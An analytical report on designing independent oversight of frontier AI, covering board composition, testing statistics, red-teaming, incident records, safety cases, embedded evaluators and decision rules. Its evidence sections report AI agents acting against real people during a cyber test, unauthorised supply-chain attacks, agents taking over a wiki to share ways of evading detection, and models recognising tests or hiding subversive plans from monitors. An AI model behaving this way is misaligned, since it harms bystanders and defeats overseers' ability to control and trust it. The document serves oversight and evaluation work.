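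Pay creates a similar difficulty. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who went to both of the year's official meetings earned $15,000 plus travel. Members of Meta's board work part-time for reported six-figure salaries. A member who depends on a salary has more to lose by annoying the company, but a board that meets twice a year can't follow a training run or respond to an incident that unfolds over days, as the Hugging Face one did.

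A body that reviews frontier AI models probably has to pay its members salaries and prevent its funder from using the money to influence them. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which has an annual budget of $20 million, through a trust that it funds several years in advance. This makes it harder for the company to punish a decision by cutting the next year's budget.

### Google's council and Axon's board

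In 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Two of the appointments were controversial, and employees petitioned to have those members removed. One group published its protest under the name Googlers Against Transphobia. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter over the way Google had set up the council. Google closed the council one week after announcing it.

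Schuett and colleagues blame much of this trouble on the choice of initial members and recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose well. Such a committee would probably have foreseen the trouble. It might also have overcorrected by choosing eight people nobody at Google could object to, which would have reduced the controversy without necessarily making the council more useful.

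Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had been running for three years when most of its members resigned in June 2022 over the company's plan for school drones. The problem was that Axon could announce the plan without asking the board. The choice of members doesn't seem to have been at fault. They were independent enough to leave, perhaps partly because few of them could have been living on their board pay of $15,000 a year.

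Resignation is a poor substitute for a veto because a member can use it only once and it removes the members most willing to object. Later in 2022, Axon announced a new council, with eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain, to give feedback on a limited number of products.

### How much nine opinions are worth

It is tempting to deal with a weak board by making it bigger. If nine members each have a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, and they judge independently, the chance that at least five of them are right is:

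Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the nine members. The majority is right about 90% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time.

Most of that gain depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose instead that the nine share a single view in half of all cases, which is right 70% of the time, and judge independently in the other half. The correlation between any two members' errors is then 0.5. The majority is right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80% of cases, so the board loses half the gain from having nine members.

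A unanimous vote is also much less reassuring when members share a view. Nine independent members would all be wrong in about one case in 50,000, while the board with the shared view would be unanimously wrong in about one in seven.

The loss is easier to see when members give estimates, such as the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid. Let each member's estimate have an error variance of σ², and let the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* estimates then has the variance:

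σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has the variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the board is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For nine members with a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. As the board grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example, so even a thousand such members would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

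The table applies the formula to some real and proposed bodies. The correlations are illustrative, not measurements of these boards.

| Body | Members | Independent opinions if correlation is 0.5 | Independent opinions if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB, legal minimum | 5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Jordan's AI committee, proposed minimum | 7 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Google's council | 8 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Axon's ethics board | 11 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
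| Microsoft's AETHER committee | 20 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

If the correlation between members is 0.5, expanding the board from five members to twenty increases its value by about 14%. Keeping five members and reducing the correlation to 0.1 more than doubles the board's value.

Shared blind spots are a serious problem for a board whose members come from one professional circle. Nine AI safety researchers may have trained with the same people, read the same papers and worried about the same scenarios. They would probably be very good at finding the dangers their field has studied, but they might all miss the same danger outside it. Jordan's committee has this weakness because all the expertise sought from its members is in designing and programming AI.

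Members with different backgrounds can still make correlated errors if they all rely on the same company briefing. They can also influence each other, so it helps to have them write down their views before anyone speaks.

### When the experts come from the companies

A board could avoid ties to the industry by excluding anyone who has worked in it, but it would then lack inside knowledge and could be easy to mislead. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* quotes Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, who warns that board members may not know the right questions to ask about an AI tool. Companies don't always volunteer a tool's weaknesses.

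Former employees have that knowledge, but they also have shares and friends in the company, and perhaps hope for another job. The IRB rule on conflicts covers interests in a particular project, so it would apply to a member who owned part of the company under review but would be less likely to apply to one who hoped to work there. An AI body would need to require members to sell their shares and to wait before taking a job at any company they had reviewed. Hiring from a rival company doesn't solve the problem, because the rival gains if the project under review is delayed.

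The correlation formula gives a rough idea of how much expertise to give up for independence. Suppose a board has nine insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and two of them are replaced with outsiders whose errors are typically twice as large but unrelated to anybody else's. In units of σ², the seven remaining insiders contribute 7 + 42 × 0.5 = 28 to the variance of the total, and each outsider contributes 4. The average of all nine is then as accurate as the average of 81/36 = 2.25 independent insiders, compared with 1.8 before. The outsiders make the board less accurate only if their typical error is almost three times as large as an insider's.

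Outsiders can be much less expert than the company's staff and still improve the board, within limits. A local minister might be far more than three times as wrong as an engineer about whether a test environment is properly sealed. A network security specialist from a bank might judge this nearly as well as the company's own staff, without sharing their assumptions about how models behave. Jackson suggests recruiting academic computer scientists, at least for particular cases. An AI body could also look for people who have investigated air crashes or run high-security biology laboratories. Some academics have company funding or former students at the companies, so a university post doesn't prove independence.

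The body could also follow the IRB rule and let industry experts advise without voting. Tumilty and colleagues found that boards considered outside experts helpful when they brought them in, though there is little research on how often they do so. Experts may keep most of their influence even without a vote, because lay members rely heavily on scientists. Two experts from different backgrounds would be better than one, because the voting members could see where they disagree.

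Detailed knowledge can also mislead people, as it may have misled OpenAI's staff when they let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert in June 2026. Someone who knew less about hacking tests might have found the alert more alarming. This is a reason to include some outsiders on an oversight body, but not to fill it with them.

### Whether review boards agree with each other

If membership matters, boards with different members should sometimes reach different decisions about the same project. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) tested this by sending the same application to 12 British ethics committees, whose members didn't know that others had it too (*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*). The proposed trial would compare continuing premature babies' milk feeds during blood transfusions with stopping them, both of which were common practice. It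 would enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

Nine of the 12 committees eventually approved the trial and three rejected it. Two committees picked at random would have reached opposite verdicts 41% of the time. A researcher who could try a second committee after a refusal would get approval about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for a single attempt. An AI developer should therefore not be able to choose its reviewer or go to another after a refusal.

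None of the committees objected to taking the trial's data from electronic patient records, and all three rejections were over the opt-out consent. The dispute over consent was mostly about what the researchers owed the parents, so more data on the babies would not have settled it. The experiment is a limited measure of consistency because only 27 of the 88 committees asked agreed to take part, and the trial included features likely to test them. But an earlier review, Silberman and Kahn's *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2011), also found that boards given identical proposals sometimes asked for different or even competing revisions.

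England now routinely checks whether its research ethics committees review projects consistently. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes exercises in which several of the country's 67 committees review the same project and officials compare the minutes. It proposes a consistency score, calculated by dividing the number of top themes in the committees' discussions by the number of all themes raised. An AI agency could run a similar check by occasionally giving one application to two separate panels.

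Panels from the same professional circle might score high on agreement because they all missed the same problem. When risks are unmeasured, a second panel can be useful if it raises a problem the first never considered. Inconsistency is more worrying when both panels discuss the same problem and one approves what the other refuses.

### Whether review boards protect people

There is very little evidence that review boards protect research subjects. In a 2011 systematic review, Abbott and Grady found only 43 studies of how American academic IRBs were structured and how they performed, and they called for data on the harms participants actually experience. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched more widely in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found 198 studies. More than half examined the boards' structures and procedures. None was a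 controlled trial, and only two followed projects or boards over time. The protection of human subjects was among the least studied outcomes.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (2016) reports a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 board panels at large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and usually asked for changes to it. Half of the reviews did not compare the risks with the benefits. About a fifth of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce that risk.

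A panel may have skipped a point because the application had already dealt with it well, so the figures don't prove that the reviews were bad. But they fit with what Tumilty and colleagues found about lay members and consent forms. Everyone on a panel can criticise a document, whatever their training. An AI oversight body could easily spend its time on the wording of a safety report in the same way.

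Nobody has shown whether boards prevent harm, for practical reasons. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) notes that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to find a comparison group of people who took part in risky, unreviewed research. Researchers also know that a board will read their plans, so they may never submit the worst ones. Studying a single board would therefore underestimate the whole system's effect.

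The rules on membership rest more on argument than on data. Tumilty and colleagues found few studies of how a board's membership affects its decisions, and none on including the perspectives of research participants. The argument for having outsiders is still good, but nobody can tell from the evidence on medical ethics boards whether a board needs one or four of them. Follow-up research has also run into obstacles. Nicholls and colleagues mention a team that had trouble getting ethical approval to find out what had happened to studies after ethics committees approved them.

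## What evidence can be asked for when the risk has no number

An oversight body that can't get a defensible probability can still ask for capability tests, deliberate attacks on the model, controlled trials with people, records of past incidents, written safety arguments and expert judgement. The company under review produces or pays for much of this evidence, so reviewers need to know how each kind can mislead them.

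### Capability tests and the rule of three

A capability test checks whether a model can complete a task. Developers run most of these tests, and outside firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run others. One success is strong evidence of a capability, since a model that has broken into a realistic test network can probably break into similar real ones. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

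Developers also test how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The best possible result is no failures at all, and reviewers can work out how much that is worth. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

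(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a model fails in none of *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

If a developer reports 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that is up to 1,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, but the developer would need three million clean runs to bring the upper limit down to one a day. No realistic number of runs is enough for a harm that would be intolerable even once.

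Clean runs can also provide fewer independent trials than their number suggests. If a developer runs each of 30 tasks 100 times, and the model always behaves the same way on a given task, there are effectively 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. Reviewers should ask how many different tasks there were, as well as how many runs.

The limit doesn't hold if real use differs from the test. Say 1% of customers' requests are of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails on a fifth of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, or 2,000 failures a day, which is twice the supposed maximum. The testers could run a million more of the same trials without seeing any of these failures. Malicious users make this worse because they look for such requests.

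Repeated testing fails if the model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use. More trials would then give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests, which would be lower than the rate in real use. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company are a useful check, since that work looks less like a test.

### The UK institute's December 2026 results

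Even a good test result can go out of date within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI, which built the simulation, reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

AISI then built harder networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it had no planted weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run.

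| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network. The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for successes, so the model's success rate there is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

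The results show that the models can find their own way into a fairly well-secured network, though a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public version, or whether the models could break into a company's network while its security staff were watching.

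A reviewer who had only seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail might have expected Zero Energy to be a useful barrier for years. An earlier outside test of GPT-6 Astra was also partly reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest, "Elite" ones. The two tests had different targets, so their results don't contradict each other, but the zero score on the Elite challenges gave little warning of what the model would do to AISI's hardest network.

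High scores have a different problem. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the original test can no longer distinguish this model from a stronger one, because it already has the maximum score.

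Extrapolating from past progress is of limited help. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by nearly 6. An oversight body would do well to set a fairly early expiry date for every test result it accepts.

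### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Developers do much of it themselves, and AISI has its own red team. An attack that works proves that the model has a weakness and often gives the developer an idea of how to fix it. When every attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attackers may have lacked time or imagination.

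OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a criminal can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be:

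1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. It could also be higher, because someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it. A refusal rate is an average over the attacks the company chose to include. Reviewers would learn more by examining the attacks that got through and asking how hard anyone outside the company had tried to find new ones.

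Red teams can also look for harmful actions a model takes without being asked. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other systems rely on. Refusal tests can't detect this behaviour, because they only measure how a model responds to harmful requests.

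Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents "took sustained action against real people" outside their task. The institute had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. A reviewer who asks for more realistic attacks should also ask where the tests will run and who will monitor them.

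### A trial with 153 novices

Tests of a model alone leave out the person using it. A model might answer many questions about viruses correctly and still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a lab. The best way to find out whether it helps is a randomised trial, in which people are assigned by chance to work with or without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,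 without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

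Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

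Reviewers assessing misuse usually want to know how much a model adds to what people could already do, and a controlled trial can measure this. A trial can also correct an impression left by benchmarks. Leading models outperform experts on some biology tests, yet in one trial both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Such trials are slow and narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over, and the paper appeared six months after that. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the results are weak evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Industry can also help fund such trials, as the Frontier Model Forum did here. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Loss of control can't ethically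 be tested this way, because one group would have to be exposed to a catastrophe.

### Incident records

Incident records describe things that have gone wrong, sometimes in ways no tester had thought to test for. Companies write most of them, and victims, journalists and outside researchers supply others.

Companies have a reason to leave incidents out of their announcements. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, and that researchers found out later. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. An oversight body that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have missed a precedent for the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

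Compulsory reporting would help. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. But a company can only report the incidents it notices, so one that installs better monitoring will find more of them and may look more dangerous than a careless rival. Reviewers should be cautious about comparing companies by their number of incidents.

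A single incident can be more informative than a count of incidents if someone independent investigates it. In July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer after an AI agent defies human intentions, and of the access investigators might need. The most useful finding for the oversight body is often why existing controls failed, because the next project may rely on the same ones.

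A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If each year counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe show only, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance is below about 53%. Ruling out an annual chance above 4% with the same confidence would take more than 70 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it and the oversight body looks for faults in it. Its advantage over a folder of test results is that the developer must explain what each result is supposed to prove.

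OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, which make a good outline for a short safety case. The evidence and doubts below are illustrative.

**Claim:** Staff can use this model for programming inside the company without a serious risk of subversion.

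| Argument | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A search of training tasks for cases in which the model earned rewards by evading controls | The search may miss indirect encouragement |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Red-team results from situations that offer the model something to gain | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs from six weeks of work by staff | Six weeks may not include the situations that matter |
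| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials in which testers plant suspicious reasoning and count how often monitors flag it | The model's written reasoning may not reflect what it is doing |

A reviewer can first check what the claim covers. This one covers programming inside the company, so it doesn't support releasing the model or putting it in charge of security systems. The reviewer can then ask whether each piece of evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. The logs are very weak evidence if a subversive model would have left equally clean ones.

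The reviewer should also ask whether one problem could make all four arguments fail together. For example, an unnoticed flaw in training could produce a model that recognises tests, behaves well in ordinary work and keeps its plans out of its written reasoning. The developer should look for such a flaw even if each argument seems sound on its own.

METR has reviewed several arguments of this sort. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In May 2026, METR was more critical of a later Anthropic risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating AI research (METR, 2026).

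Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked a way for AI research to speed up substantially at an earlier stage. METR could make these criticisms without estimating the risk. If a reviewer shows that an argument is bad but not that the model is dangerous, what should happen next depends on who has the burden of proof.

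The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer who writes it wants approval. The developer picks the claim and the evidence, and a well-written document can distract reviewers from a hazard it leaves out. One remedy would be to pay a separate team to write the best case against approval. That team would need much the same access as the developer's staff, and companies may be reluctant to give it.

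### What an expert's 4% means

An oversight body can also ask experts how likely they think a disaster is. It can commission these estimates itself, which makes it less dependent on the company, and it can ask about events that have never happened.

In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15%, the risk has to average about 6% a year in the second and third years, so Christiano apparently expects the annual risk to grow.

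He gave reasons as well as numbers. He argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could make it improve very rapidly, and that current training rewards agents in ways that could lead them to seek power or hide what they are doing. These reasons are more useful to a reviewer than the percentages because the reviewer can examine them. For example, a reviewer could ask a company how much of its research its models already do.

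Christiano warned that his numbers were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". He used them to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is. A board could reasonably take his 4% to mean that a well-informed person considers the danger serious and near. It would be a mistake to multiply 4% by the cost of a catastrophe and compare the result with the profits from a release, as though the figure were an insurer's estimate.

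A year without disaster wouldn't settle whether the annual risk is 4% or 0.04%. The chance of such a year is 96% at the higher risk and 99.96% at the lower, so someone who began by considering the two estimates equally likely would end the year putting them at 49% and 51%.

Estimates from different people are also hard to combine. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Christiano estimated a different event over a different period, so an average of the two would be meaningless.

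Structured methods can remove some of the confusion from expert estimates. The organisers define the event and the period exactly, then ask each expert privately for an estimate and their reasons. The experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Including questions that will have answers within a few months also helps reviewers see who forecasts well.

When checked against results, expert predictions have been wrong in both directions, so a reviewer can't correct for the errors by adjusting every estimate the same way. In a study that accompanied the Hong trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasts greatly overestimated how much AI would help. AISI made the opposite mistake when it expected Zero Energy to last.

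### What reviewers need to see for themselves

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. To do that, reviewers need to test unfinished versions of a model and read the raw records as well as the finished report. Otherwise they can't tell whether 3,000 clean runs were all the runs or only the good ones. They also need to talk to the staff who did the work, preferably without a manager in the room.

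On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access of this kind. According to Nolan, they would see what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Their job would include checking that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

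The access began about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and that Anthropic can require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

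One of the two results METR published on November 5 was a study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's arrangement with Anthropic limited the evidence it could publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

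The other result was a partial disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's ability to publish this counts in the arrangement's favour.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing details that help a rival move faster would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. But the redactions are in some tension with the promise of no editorial control, and outsiders often can't check the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions. An oversight body with a duty of confidentiality could avoid this problem by reading the full version. As a precedent, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's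 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

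Hiring more evaluators from other backgrounds would reduce the problem of social ties, and METR can probably afford to, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a company is most likely to withdraw voluntary access when the findings are worst. Anthropic's proposed rules would partly fix this by requiring every large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and by setting up a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

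OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

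Under those terms, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An engineer's private worry may be the earliest sign of trouble, yet it might never reach the public. An oversight body should insist that evaluators can report such a worry directly to the body, before anyone at the company has decided whether to confirm it.

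## How to decide without a probability

An oversight body can collect all the evidence it asked for and still not know how likely a disaster is. It then needs a rule for deciding, and it should choose that rule before it sees the case. Different rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence, so a company that could pick the rule afterwards would have a good chance of finding one that allowed its project.

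### One release under four rules

Suppose a company wants to release a model. The release is worth 100 if it goes well and −2,000 if it leads to a disaster, in whatever units the body uses to add up the benefits to everyone. The body can approve the release, refuse it permanently, or delay it for more tests. The tests catch 80% of disasters, and when they catch one, the company drops the project and the result is 0. To keep the sums simple, assume that testing reduces the value only of a release that goes well, from 100 to 90.

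| What would happen | Release now | Delay for tests | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| A disaster that the tests catch | −2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A disaster that the tests miss | −2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |

If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected values are:

release = 100(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p* = 100 − 2,100*p*

delay = 90(1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 2,000*p* = 90 − 490*p*

refusal = 0

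Release and delay have the same expected value when 1,610*p* = 10, which makes *p* about 0.6%. Release has the highest expected value when *p* is below that, delay when *p* is between that and 18%, and refusal when *p* is above 18%.

A body with a defensible probability could decide by expected value alone. But if its experts' estimates of *p* range from 0.1% to 10%, and none of them can show that the others are wrong, expected value gives no single answer. Release comes out ahead by about 8 if *p* is 0.1%, and delay by 151 if it is 10%.

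The body could average the estimates, but the result would depend on how much weight it gave each expert. If it had only the highest and lowest estimates, it would have to put about 95% of the weight on the lowest before release became the better choice. This is a useful way to put the question to a board, because few people would be that sure which expert was right.

Another rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret across the range of probabilities is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option at the same probability. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value in the range is highest. The most cautious rule is to ignore probability and avoid the worst possible outcome.

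| | Release now | Delay for tests | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value if *p* is 0.1% | 97.9 | 89.5 | 0 |
| Expected value if *p* is 10% | −110 | 41 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 151 | 8.4 | 97.9 |
| Lowest expected value | −110 | 41 | 0 |
| Worst possible outcome | −2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |

The regret rule and the worst-case expected value both favour delay, but avoiding the worst possible outcome favours refusal, because the tests could miss a disaster.

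The regret result depends on comparing expected values. If the body compared actual outcomes instead, the largest regret from delay would be 2,000, from a disaster that the tests missed, and the largest from refusal would be 100, so the regret rule would favour refusal. A body that adopts "minimise regret" as its policy should say whether it compares expected values or actual outcomes.

### What the answers depend on

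Delay does well in this example largely because the tests are good. But nobody can check the 80% figure without a record of disasters, and it could be far lower if the model recognises the tests.

The next table changes one assumption in the example at a time and keeps the others fixed. The rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome favours refusal in every row.

| Change to the example | Smallest maximum regret | Best worst-case expected value |
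|---|---|---|
| None | Delay | Delay |
| The highest estimate is 1% | Release | Delay |
| The highest estimate is 20% | Delay | Refuse |
| The tests catch 50% of disasters | Delay | Refuse |
| A disaster costs 200,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

The worst-case rule gives a lot of power to the most pessimistic expert. A single estimate of 20% could turn a delay into a refusal, whatever the other experts thought, so companies would soon argue about who sat on the panel. The regret rule is less sensitive to a single high estimate, and would keep favouring delay until the highest estimate passed about 38%. However, it also depends on the most optimistic expert's estimate, which is why it favours release when the estimates run from 0.1% to 1%.

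The rule that avoids the worst possible outcome ignores probability, so it would refuse the release even if every expert agreed that the chance of disaster was one in a billion. Its answer also depends on refusal being perfectly safe, which the example simply assumes.

The decision depends most on the size of the disaster. With a loss of 200,000, the regret rule switches to refusal, and even the most optimistic expert would prefer a delay to an immediate release. Someone who thinks a release could contribute to human extinction might consider 200,000 far too low. Two board members could agree on every probability and still disagree about the decision because they had different disasters in mind.

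A rule that favours delay won't necessarily favour it forever, as a developer might fear. In the example, if *p* starts at 10% and the model passes the tests, the probability of disaster falls to about 2.2%, which still justifies another delay. Passing a second set of tests that is just as good but has different blind spots lowers it to about 0.4%, and release becomes the better choice. Even the most pessimistic expert should then be willing to approve. Repeating the first tests wouldn't have this effect, because they would miss the same disasters again.

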